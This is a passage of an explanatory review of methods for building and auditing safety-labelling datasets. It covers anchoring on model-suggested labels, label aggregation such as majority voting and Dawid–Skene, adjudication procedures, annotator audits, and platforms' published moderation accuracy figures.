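*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to check an existing scale. The dataset covers images, users' requests about them and models' responses. Three safety models separately judge each request and response, and the 12 possible combinations of verdicts map onto five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, with three levels of disagreement in between. Three people then judged 500 pairs each, choosing the riskier item or a tie.

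| Pairs | Number | People chose the expected answer | People reversed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 500 | 67.6% (tie) | n/a |
| One level apart | 500 | 61.8% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 500 | 80.2% | 5.8% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that in 89.2% of pairs from different levels, people did not reverse the order. This figure counts ties as successes, so someone who always answered "tie" would score 100%, and someone who chose randomly among the three answers would score 67%. The stricter column is more useful, and it shows that the scale separates distant levels well but neighbouring ones only moderately.

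The levels also measure agreement among the three models, which is slightly different from severity. A mild insult that all three label unsafe ranks above a grave threat that one of them fails to label unsafe. Human comparisons can reveal such cases only if the sample includes enough of them.

This study did not ask people to rate the same items directly, so it cannot show whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable. A team could test that by having two separate groups each rate and compare the same few hundred items. If the two groups' comparisons produce nearly the same order but their ratings do not, comparisons are worth the extra work. A reasonable compromise is to use comparisons to place a set of reference examples on the scale, then have annotators rate new messages against those examples.

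### Showing annotators a model's label

Many labelling tools now show annotators a label from a language model and ask them to confirm or change it. This should save time and catch mistakes, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked which themes came up in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, either as a line of text or as options already highlighted.

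In the main dataset, annotators with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt on average, compared with 54 seconds for those without. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, but they did no better on the questions that checked their basic understanding.

Annotators' labels changed a lot when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. A majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when the suggestions were shown. All five annotators chose the same proposed label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted. One theme, making decisions based on data, appeared 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

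The labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions could no longer serve as an independent test of GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The task had no correct answers, and the unassisted annotators disagreed a good deal, so GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have included themes they had missed.

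A language model's suggestions may influence even expert annotators. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who identified topics in transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when working alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

To learn how often people accept wrong suggestions, researchers need a task with known answers. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) wrote suggested greenhouse gas figures and planted errors in them. They presented the figures as ones an AI had extracted from company reports and had 2,784 people check them.

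People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. Safety labelling errors are most like this last kind, because an annotator has to work through the rule to notice a wrong label on the truck message.

The study also tested three ways of changing how carefully people checked.

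| What varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whether people had to supply the right figure when rejecting a suggestion | They rejected fewer suggestions, missing more errors but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures |
| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect on later answers |
| A bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

Beck and colleagues present the first result as a warning about extra work. However, overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step (68%) than without it (66%), and the difference disappeared in their fuller statistical model. The warning is still relevant to safety work, where missing a harmful message may be worse than a false alarm. If annotators have to justify changing the model's label but not accepting it, accepting is easier. Asking for a reason in both cases, or in neither, would remove that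 incentive.

People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey it is based on. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show whether people would have been more accurate on their own.

Wrong suggestions are especially harmful when several people label each item. Suppose three annotators working without suggestions each mislabel 10% of messages, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose they see suggestions from a model that is also wrong on 10% of messages, and each annotator independently catches 31% of its errors and never changes a correct label. A single annotator's error rate would fall to 6.9%, but the majority vote's would rise to 7.7%, because at least two of the three would usually miss the same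 model error.

Some evidence favours showing annotators suggested labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a model's suggestions agreed more with one another, labelled more accurately, and corrected many of the model's mistakes.

The most relevant result for safety comes from Google, where Thomas and colleagues had a language model pick out the words behind its verdict and highlighted them in the text that raters were reviewing. Compared with the previous two weeks, the raters' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. The raters had volunteered, and the researchers did not assign the highlighting at random, so a change in the content or greater enthusiasm could explain part of the gain. Still, highlighting has one clear advantage over a suggested label,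 because the rater has to read the words before deciding what they mean. It could fail on harms that no particular word indicates.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels personal attributes of speakers in several languages, uses a different safeguard. Annotators judge each item before they see the model's answer. The model found some cases they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker who complained that a dish did not look vegetarian. Because the first answers are kept, the team can still measure how well annotators agree without help, count how often they switch to the model's answer, and check a sample of the switches. This procedure loses most of the time that the model could save, because a person still has to judge every item.

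## Combining repeated labels and resolving disagreements

When several people label the same message, the team usually has to settle on one label. Most teams take a majority vote. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, the teams behind only three datasets reported using a statistical model of the annotators instead.

### Majority voting and shared errors

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. It works well if annotators make mistakes independently, meaning that one annotator's error on a message does not make another annotator more likely to make the same error.

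Take the annotators from the active learning example, who have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. At 1.85% prevalence, about 63% of one annotator's self-harm labels are correct. Now suppose three of them vote independently. The majority catches a self-harm message if at least two of them do:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

It wrongly marks another message as self-harm only if at least two of them make that mistake:

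0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 ≈ 0.0003

In the last column of the table, all three also misread the same 0.5% of the other messages, for example by taking quoted song lyrics for personal statements.

| Per 100,000 messages | One annotator | Three, independent errors | Three, with a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm messages labelled as self-harm | 1,665 | 1,798 | 1,798 |
| Other messages labelled as self-harm | 982 | 29 | 520 |
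| Share of self-harm labels that are correct | 63% | 98% | 78% |

Voting removes nearly all the independent false alarms but none of the 491 caused by a shared misreading, so adding annotators who share that misreading barely helps. Even a huge panel that caught every self-harm message would have a precision of only 79%. Agreement figures would not reveal the problem, because the annotators are unanimous about those 491 messages.

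Annotators often make the same errors because they read the same unclear instructions, see the same suggestion from a model, or come from backgrounds in which nobody knows a certain insult.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A team might want to give more weight to the votes of its more accurate annotators, but it can't measure accuracy directly without gold labels. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together.

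The model gives each annotator an error matrix, which lists how likely they are to choose each label for each possible true label. With two labels, this amounts to a recall and a false-positive rate. The calculation usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas. The first step estimates the error matrices and the prevalence of each label from the current labels. The second uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label:

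P(true label of item i is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(zᵢ₁ | k) × θ₂(zᵢ₂ | k) × …

Here πₖ is the prevalence of label k, zᵢ₁ is the label that annotator 1 gave item i, and θ₁(zᵢ₁ | k) is the probability that annotator 1 gives that label to an item whose true label is k. The steps repeat until the estimates converge.

Suppose annotators A, B and C label 20 messages.

| A | B | C | Messages | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
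| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 4 | Harmful |
| Acceptable | Harmful | Harmful | 1 | Harmful |
| Acceptable | Harmful | Acceptable | 5 | Acceptable |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Harmful | 5 | Acceptable |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 5 | Acceptable |

Majority vote labels 5 messages as harmful and 15 as acceptable, so the estimated prevalence of harm is 0.25. Judged against these labels, A caught 4 of the 5 harmful messages and flagged none of the acceptable ones. B and C each caught all 5 but also flagged 5 of the 15 acceptable ones.

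Now consider the one message that B and C marked as harmful and A did not:

- If it is harmful, A missed it and the others caught it: 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.05.
- If it is acceptable, A was right and the others both raised a false alarm: 0.75 × 1 × ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 0.083.

The probability that the message is harmful is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.083), or about 0.38, so the model overturns the vote. The other 19 labels stay the same. In the next round, this message counts as 0.38 of a harmful one, which raises A's estimated recall from 0.80 to 0.91 and the others' false-positive rates from 0.33 to 0.36. The probability then falls to 0.16.

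The reasoning is sensible, because two people who flag a third of all acceptable messages will sometimes flag the same one by coincidence. But B and C may have recognised a coded insult that A didn't know. The model can't account for this because it assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on all messages with the same true label. Twenty messages are also far too few for a real estimate.

### When weighting beats voting

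Weighting helps most when annotators differ greatly in skill or make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this with twelve simulated annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. In one version, all twelve were more likely to miss a positive item than to raise a false alarm. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Weighting each vote by the annotator's overall accuracy also recovered 79.4%, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed positives from false alarms.

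In a version without the two bad annotators, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. These results come from simulated labels for shop products, and simulated annotators share misreadings only if the researchers design them to.

Other models make different assumptions. GLAD estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each annotator, so a mistake on a hard item counts less against the annotator. MACE assumes that annotators either give the true label or answer without regard to it, which makes it well suited to finding careless annotators. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses both models, along with majority voting and Dawid–Skene, as baselines for newer methods.

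### When weighting fails

Dawid–Skene also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and it can produce worse labels than majority voting when they don't. Suppose three of five annotators wrongly believe that quoting a slur to condemn it is hateful. A majority vote will mislabel those messages. Dawid–Skene will probably mislabel them too, and it will also estimate that the two annotators who understood the rule often miss hateful content. It will then give less weight to their "acceptable" votes on every other message.

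Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add terms to the aggregation model for pairs of judges who tend to vote together, so that agreement between judges who are likely to make the same mistakes counts for less. They had six language models judge whether online comments were toxic and compared the combined verdicts with human majority labels. Accuracy was 69% with majority voting, 72% with weighted voting and 79% with their fullest model. They also prove that a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges it adds, even when each judge is better than chance.

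This would be harder to do with people, because a hundred crowdworkers form 4,950 pairs, and many of those pairs will never have labelled the same message. The six judges form only 15 pairs, and all six labelled every comment.

Sparse data is also a problem for the basic model. An annotator who labels 100 messages at 1.85% prevalence will see about two harmful ones, so their estimated recall is mostly limited to 0%, 50% or 100%. More categories make this worse. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video clips, held the labels of a trusted gold set fixed and used each annotator's errors on it as a starting estimate of their error rates. The team's own experts had no record in the crowd data, so the team credited them with 50 correct labels at the start. Gold items can also expose a misreading that annotators share, but only if they include the kind of message being misread and the experts who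 labelled them read it correctly.

### Discussion, a senior adjudicator or another vote

Many teams instead have people settle disputed labels. Suppose two annotators from the first example label all 100,000 messages and a third person decides the roughly 2,280 on which they disagree. If the third person is another independent annotator, the final labels are the same as if all three had voted on every message, because a third vote cannot change the result when the first two agree, but the team needs about 202,000 labels instead of 300,000. If the third person is an expert who is always right, only about 28 errors remain.

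However, neither would see the 491 messages that both annotators misread in the same way. If only disagreements go to adjudication, even a perfect adjudicator cannot correct errors that the annotators share.

The annotators could also discuss the message until they agree. This works well when one of them has noticed something that the other overlooked, and the discussion often reveals a gap in the rules. But a confident or senior person may win the argument without being right. Agreement after a discussion also can't be used to measure reliability, so the team should record the original labels before the annotators talk.

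A senior adjudicator is faster and tends to be more consistent, but one person's misreading can affect every disputed label. An independent vote by people who did not give the first labels avoids this risk and the social pressure of a discussion. However, it costs more, and the voters may miss a detail that a short conversation would have brought out.

There is little evidence on which of these methods gives the most accurate labels. The researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues found it hard to decide whether annotators should work independently or reach a consensus, but the interviews did not measure the effect of either. Teams could reasonably have annotators discuss disagreements while the labelling rules are still changing, and vote independently once the rules are stable. A team could compare the methods by using each to settle the same few hundred disputed messages and checking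 the results against labels from outside experts.

### The JudiBench procedure

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. Its benchmark, JudiBench, tests safety models on requests that may include images and on proposed answers to those requests. Each item is labelled allow, warn (help, but with a warning or a change), review (check something first) or refuse.

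1. Two annotators from a pool of five label the item independently, without help from a model.
2. A language model judges the same item separately.
3. If the annotators disagree, or the model differs from them, a lead adjudicator and a second language model each propose an answer.
4. The three annotators who have not yet labelled the item compare the proposals, without knowing who wrote which, and vote.

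The second step can catch errors that the annotators share. The pairs of annotators agreed on 23,787 of the 27,819 items used for training and testing (85.5%, kappa 0.755). The 4,032 disagreements went to adjudication, along with 932 items that the annotators had agreed on and that were reviewed only because the model disagreed. (Teams also use several models in this way to find items for human review in finished datasets.) However, the model may share some of the annotators' misreadings, and so may the three voters, who come from the same pool as the annotators.

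Hiding who wrote each proposal is a useful precaution. Voters might otherwise defer to the lead adjudicator, or accept or reject a proposal because it came from a model.

Agreement varies widely between labels, which the overall figure does not show. The table, calculated from He and colleagues' counts, shows how often both annotators chose each label when at least one of them did.

| Label | Both chose it | Only one chose it | Agreement |
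|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15,344 | 2,247 | 87% |
| Warn | 2,974 | 2,972 | 50% |
| Review | 2,256 | 1,496 | 60% |
| Refuse | 3,213 | 1,349 | 70% |

Both annotators chose "warn" for only half of the 5,946 items that at least one of them marked "warn". He and colleagues report 91% agreement between "warn" and "review", but this counts only items where both annotators chose one of those two labels. The annotators directly contradicted each other on just 82 items, which one marked "allow" and the other "refuse". But 57% of the disagreements were about whether to help now (allow or warn) or hold back (review or refuse), which makes a difference to the user.

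These figures describe the labels before adjudication. They show that the middle categories are difficult, but not how many of the final labels are right.

### Keeping the individual labels

All these procedures assume that one label is correct. Röttger and colleagues argue that reducing the answers to a single label defeats the purpose of descriptive annotation, which is to capture annotators' differing views. If 40 of 100 people find a chatbot's reply offensive and 60 do not, the label "acceptable" is a poor summary because it omits the view of the 40.

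Individual labels can also make better training data than the majority label alone. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on DICES, the set of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. Some models learned from the majority label and others from the share of people who chose each label. The correlation between the models' uncertainty about new conversations and people's disagreement was 0.44 with majority labels, 0.65 with the shares from three annotators and 0.77 with those from 58. Most of the improvement therefore came with only three labels per conversation, which many teams already collect but discard after combining them.

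Making the model less certain about everything works less well than training it on people's actual answers. In Kohli's main experiment, on whether one sentence follows from another, it left the correlation at 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.64 for a model trained on those answers.

The main argument for resolving disagreements into a single label is that a deployed policy needs one decision. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. Röttger and colleagues accept this argument for prescriptive annotation. For example, a company enforcing a rule on threats doesn't have to give equal weight to an annotator who overlooked half the rule.

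These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a team can keep every label, still record a decision, and later change the decision rule without paying for new labels. For example, if missing a harmful message is four times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should act whenever the probability of harm is above 20%, so a majority vote would be too lenient.

The team has to know whether the votes are attempts at a correct answer or personal opinions. With the independent annotators in the first example, a two-to-one vote for "self-harm" is right about 94% of the time, because false alarms are rare. If three people gave their own opinions on whether a joke is offensive, a two-to-one vote that it is would very roughly suggest that two thirds of people might object. Dawid–Skene suits only the first case, because in the second it would treat a minority view as a mistake.

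### More items or more labels per item

With a budget of 10,000 labels, a team can label 10,000 messages once each or 2,000 messages five times each. Several studies have compared such choices, and the better option depends on what the labels are for.

Benchmarks are often used to find out which of two models is better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of labels that would reveal this. They simulated ratings that resembled those in five real datasets, along with one model that answered as people would and another that was somewhat worse. On DICES, scoring the models against the majority label required 1,000 labels and worked best with one label per conversation. Comparing the full range of answers required only 500 labels, with 80 per conversation.

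The second result is statistically impressive, but 500 labels at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. Six conversations are too few for a safety benchmark to represent the range of possible harms, even if they were enough to separate two simulated models.

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. If the goal is to match a majority vote, they recommend using more items.

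*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes that last recommendation less certain. The earlier simulation treated every rating as independent, but in real projects one unusually strict person may rate many items. When the researchers accounted for this on a set of social media comments, the labels needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, still with one label per comment. On DICES, the same comparison needed 5,000 labels and worked best with 40 per conversation. The preference for 40 also appeared when they did not track individual raters, so it must have another cause. It may be that they sampled the actual ratings, whereas the earlier study used a distribution fitted to them.

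Outside safety, the evidence mostly favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used data on emotions, found that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. The second extra label on an item brought less than half the benefit of the first.

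A team needs more labels per item to identify which items divide people than to predict the overall split of opinion. In Kohli's DICES experiment, three annotators gave 90% of the possible improvement in predicting the overall split, but only 62% of the possible improvement in identifying disputed conversations. With twenty annotators, these figures rose to 97% and 90%. Kohli kept the set of conversations fixed, so the experiment does not show whether the money for extra labels would have been better spent on extra conversations.

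None of these studies directly addresses a team that wants correct labels for a rare harm. One label per message would be a bad choice here, since more than a third of the self-harm labels in the first example would be wrong. But the team can give some messages more labels than others. The table compares four options, assuming that errors are independent.

| Procedure | Labels per 100,000 messages | Precision | Recall |
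|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 100,000 | 63% | 90% |
| One each, then two more if the first is "self-harm" | 105,300 | 99% | 89% |
| Two each, then a third if they disagree | 202,300 | 98% | 97% |
| Three each | 300,000 | 98% | 97% |

The second option needs only 5% more labels than labelling each message once, and it removes nearly all the false alarms. With 300,000 labels, a team could cover about 285,000 messages and correctly identify about 4,700 cases of self-harm, compared with 1,800 if every message had three labels. This option suits a team that is collecting training examples and has plenty of messages to choose from. A benchmark team might prefer the third option, because under the second nobody rechecks messages that the first annotator marked as acceptable, so 11% of the self-harm messages stay mislabelled.

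In the second option, the later annotators should not know that someone has already flagged the message, or they may go along with the first label. Mixing in some unflagged messages would help hide this and also help estimate how many cases the first annotators miss.

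## Auditing annotators' work

Adding annotators from the same pool cannot reveal a misreading that the whole pool shares. To find one, a team has to compare the annotators' labels with those of someone it trusts more, using hidden gold items, a routine second review, or blind relabelling by an auditor.

Hidden gold items are messages that an expert has already labelled. The team mixes them into the ordinary queue without marking them and scores each annotator's answers automatically. Once the gold labels exist, each check takes very little work, so a team can follow every annotator every day. However, the scores cover only the kinds of message in the gold set. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed this point, because an unrepresentative gold set will miss the same problems every time.

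In a routine second review, a more experienced person checks the annotator's label and changes it if it seems wrong. This can correct labels before they enter the dataset, but it is a poor way to measure quality because reviewers who see an existing answer may stay close to it, as annotators do when a tool shows them a model's label. A low correction rate could mean that the labels are good or that the reviewer is approving them without checking carefully.

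In blind relabelling, an auditor labels a sample of messages without seeing the annotators' answers, and the team compares the two sets of labels. This is the fairest measure of quality but also the most expensive, because a highly paid auditor has to judge each message in full.

### Why accuracy hides missed harm

When harmful messages are rare, an annotator who finds none of them can have higher accuracy than one who finds most of them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are harmful. An annotator who marks them all as safe has an accuracy of 99.9% but a recall (the share of harmful messages found) of 0%. One who finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags 20 safe messages makes 22 mistakes, which gives an accuracy of 99.78% and a recall of 80%.

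Auditing a random sample of messages doesn't help much when harmful ones are rare. If about 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, an auditor who relabels 500 has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Markov and colleagues had this problem at OpenAI, so they designed a different audit.

### OpenAI's 2022 audit

For each category of harm, Markov and colleagues randomly picked 10 messages that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the current model scored above 50%. Auditors relabelled all 20. The messages labelled harmful reveal false alarms, and the high-scoring ones give some idea of how much harm the annotators missed. The team then computed F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

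Here is a possible result for violence, assuming that no message was picked twice.

| | Both say harmful | Only annotator says harmful | Only auditor says harmful | Both say acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled harmful | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 scored above 50% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Precision is 13/16 = 0.81, recall is 13/15 = 0.87 and F1 is 0.84. All the information about missed harm comes from the four high-scoring messages that annotators had marked acceptable.

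Separate scores for each category show where annotators need retraining. An overall score could hide a serious problem with how they label self-harm content if their results on sexual content are good. Markov and colleagues report that the procedure worked much better than random audits for rare categories, but they give no figures for the comparison.

The samples are very small. If auditors confirm 8 of 10 harmful labels, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 49% to 94%. If they confirm 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. Small samples also produce false alarms about annotators. If true precision is a steady 80% in all eight of OpenAI's categories, there is a 64% chance that at least one category will score 6 out of 10 or lower in any given audit, so a team that retrained annotators after every such score would mostly be reacting to chance.

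The F1 score also doesn't show how well annotators would do on live traffic, because half of the sample is messages that annotators had labelled harmful and the rest is messages that the model scored above 50%. It can still be useful for comparing one month with the next, but only while the model stays the same, since a new model would score different messages above 50%.

The audit excludes any harmful message that annotators marked acceptable and the model scored below 50%. If neither the annotators nor the model trained on their labels can recognise a coded insult, the labels could get a perfect score in this audit even if every use of the insult is mislabelled.

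### Larger, weighted and partly random audits

A team can address these problems by auditing more messages, including some that nobody has flagged, and weighting each group's results by the group's size. The same weighting corrects prevalence estimates from selected samples.

| Group | Messages | Audited | Auditor says harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
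| Labelled acceptable, score above 50% | 500 | 200 | 100 | 250 |
| Labelled acceptable, score 50% or lower | 98,500 | 600 | 1 | 164 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 261 | 1,214 |

The estimated precision is 80%, as in the small audit, but recall is only 800/1,214, or 66%, and F1 falls to 0.72. The error rates among the flagged messages are about the same as before. Recall and F1 are lower because this estimate counts each group at its real size and includes the low-scoring messages.

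The estimate of precision is now fairly good, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%. Recall is still very uncertain, because the auditor found only one harmful message among the 600 checked, and that result is compatible with about 30 to 920 among the full 98,500. Even if the other estimates were exact, recall could be anywhere from 41% to 74%. If the auditor had found no harmful messages in the 600, there could still be nearly 500 in the 98,500.

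Auditing more low-scoring messages would narrow the range. The team could also split them by score and audit a larger share of those between, say, 10% and 50%, where missed harm is more likely. User reports and searches by someone who knows the relevant slang can find other examples. These show that a blind spot exists, but the team can't include them in the weighted estimate because it doesn't know how likely each message was to be picked.

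At 30 seconds per message, 1,000 checks take an auditor just over eight hours. An audit of that size is feasible for a whole dataset but not for each annotator. If 40 annotators had labelled the dataset, the audit would include an average of only five "harmful" labels from each. Gold items are therefore more practical for tracking individual annotators, while blind audits are better for measuring the dataset as a whole.

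### When the auditor is wrong

All these calculations treat the auditor's labels as correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful and an annotator labels all 1,000 correctly. If the auditor misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly marks 1% of acceptable ones as harmful, the auditor will mark about 28 messages as harmful, of which the annotator marked only 18. The annotator's recall will then appear to be 65%, although it is actually 100%.

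Errors that auditors and annotators share make the annotators' work appear more accurate than it is. If both wrongly believe that quoting a slur to condemn it counts as hate, the audit will record the annotators' mistakes as correct answers. This can easily happen when the auditors are promoted annotators or wrote the training materials.

A team can have two auditors independently label part of the sample. If they agree on only 85% of difficult messages, the team has no good reason to demand 95% agreement from its annotators. An outside expert can then check some of the messages on which the auditors agreed, since they may share a misreading. When an annotator and an auditor disagree, the annotator should have a chance to explain their answer, for example in a calibration session.

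### Recognisable gold items and targets tied to pay

Hidden gold items stop working once annotators recognise them. An annotator who labels 500 messages a day, 5% of them gold, will see all of a 200-item gold set in eight days, and every gold item after that is a repeat. Annotators may also notice gold items that are unusually clear, old or differently formatted. Harmful gold items stand out in a queue of ordinary traffic because most of the other messages are harmless.

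An annotator who labels 70% of harmful messages correctly will score 85% on harmful gold items if they recognise half of those items and get all of the recognised ones right. To prevent this, the team can keep replacing gold items with recent messages that experts have labelled. It can also compare gold scores with scores from occasional blind audits. If gold scores rise while audit scores stay flat, annotators have probably learned to recognise the gold items.

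Linking pay to these scores gives annotators a reason to look for gold items and to guess what the auditor would say. It can also bias labels. An annotator who thinks a message has a 30% chance of being harmful will maximise their expected accuracy by marking it acceptable. But a platform that considers missed threats much worse than false alarms would want it marked harmful.

Small samples also make such targets unfair. Suppose an annotator whose "harmful" labels are right 90% of the time loses a bonus whenever an auditor confirms fewer than 8 of 10 sampled labels. The annotator will fail about 7% of audits by chance. With one audit a month, they have a 58% chance of losing the bonus at least once in a year.

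It is unclear how much these incentives distort safety labels in practice. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate people made no meaningful difference in an experiment on checking emissions figures, but the participants did a single short task and had little opportunity to learn what the checkers wanted. It is safer to use audit scores to decide who needs help than to decide who gets paid.

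### Retraining, revising instructions and relabelling

A team can't decide what to do from an audit score alone, so the auditor needs to record why each label seems wrong and how many people made the same mistake. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels, which suggest the following responses.

| Pattern in the audit | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator breaks a rule that others apply correctly | Carelessness or misunderstanding | Retrain that person and relabel their work in the category |
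| Many annotators break the same clear rule | Poor training, or a rule that is hard to find | Retrain everyone and relabel the affected messages |
| Annotators disagree, and so do auditors | The rule does not settle the case | Revise the instructions, then relabel |
| Annotators agree with one another but not with the auditor | A shared misreading, or an auditor's error | Check the written policy before changing any labels |
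| Nobody can decide from what is on the screen | Missing context | Show more of the conversation, or drop the item |

After an audit, the team also has to correct errors in the messages that nobody checked. In the audit of 1,000 messages labelled "harmful", the auditor checked 200 and rejected 40 of the labels. Fixing only those 40 would leave about 160 similar errors among the other 800. The team has to relabel the whole group or look for a pattern in the errors, such as song lyrics, and relabel every message that fits it. Automated searches for label errors can help to find candidates for relabelling. The team then needs to check a fresh random sample to find out whether the relabelling worked.

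Alternatively, a team can discard labels. Harvey and colleagues note that it can do so by item, removing every label on a disputed message, or by annotator, removing all of one person's labels. Removing disputed messages makes the dataset easier than real traffic. Removing an annotator's labels makes sense if they answered at random, but it wastes many good labels if they misunderstood only one category.

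### Do vendors' own checks improve the labels?

Companies that sell annotation usually have their own staff review labels before the client receives them. *Quality Assured*, which compared four such companies with crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, tested what this review adds. The five providers' 924 annotators and 34 reviewers produced 57,648 masks, which are outlines of surgical instruments in frames from operation videos.

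Reviewers at the four companies could see and change each outline, so this was a routine second review, not a blind audit. The researchers obtained the outlines from before and after review through a software company that handled the projects. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference outline, and counted severe errors, such as a missed instrument.

The review improved the outlines very little. When annotators and reviewers had one of the two fuller sets of instructions, the median score did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the others. Reviewers removed a few severe errors but left the vast majority. With the shortest instructions, review did not substantially improve the outlines either.

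Better instructions helped much more than reviewers' corrections. The shortest version had 168 words, and the longest had 961 words with pictures and examples of rare cases. Annotators who received the longest version did far better than those who received the shortest, even when reviewers had corrected the second group's work. All the companies used the shortest version first, so some of the improvement may reflect experience with the project, although each annotator worked with only one version.

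Review helped more on some difficult images, such as those with poorly lit or overlapping instruments, and the researchers suggest that companies concentrate their checks on these. They also found that the companies outperformed the crowdworkers at a lower cost. About 20% of the crowdworkers' work was spam, while the companies delivered none, even though their internal review added little. Employing and supervising annotators directly may therefore matter more than checking their work afterwards.

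This evidence transfers only partly to safety text. Reviewers of text will probably also struggle when the instructions are thin, since they must apply the same unclear rule as the annotators. The finding also fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed rules greatly increased agreement about hate speech. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because moving the edge of an outline changes its score slightly, whereas changing "acceptable" to "harmful" corrects a text label completely. The instruments also have physical boundaries, which don't depend on anyone's values.

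To treat all the companies equally, the researchers answered no questions about the instructions. This left out one way reviewers can help, because in a real safety project an experienced reviewer might notice that a rule is unclear and ask the client to fix it.

A client can run a similar test by asking the vendor for the labels from before and after review, then having its own auditor relabel a sample without seeing either set. If review rarely corrects wrong labels, the money would be better spent on improving the instructions.

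### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders rarely see the results of a company's audits, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must publish figures on moderation twice a year, including indicators of how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to use a common template, which cover the second half of 2025.

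Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. If a platform calculated all three measures on the same set of items, they also determine what share of those items broke the rules:

1 − accuracy = share × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the table gives this share.

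| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
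| YouTube (users' content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

Facebook reports an accuracy of 1.00 for automated moderation that, by its own figures, misses nearly half of violating content. YouTube's accuracy is 0.989, although its recall is close to zero. Accuracy hides these misses, just as it does for an annotator who scores 99.9% by marking everything as safe.

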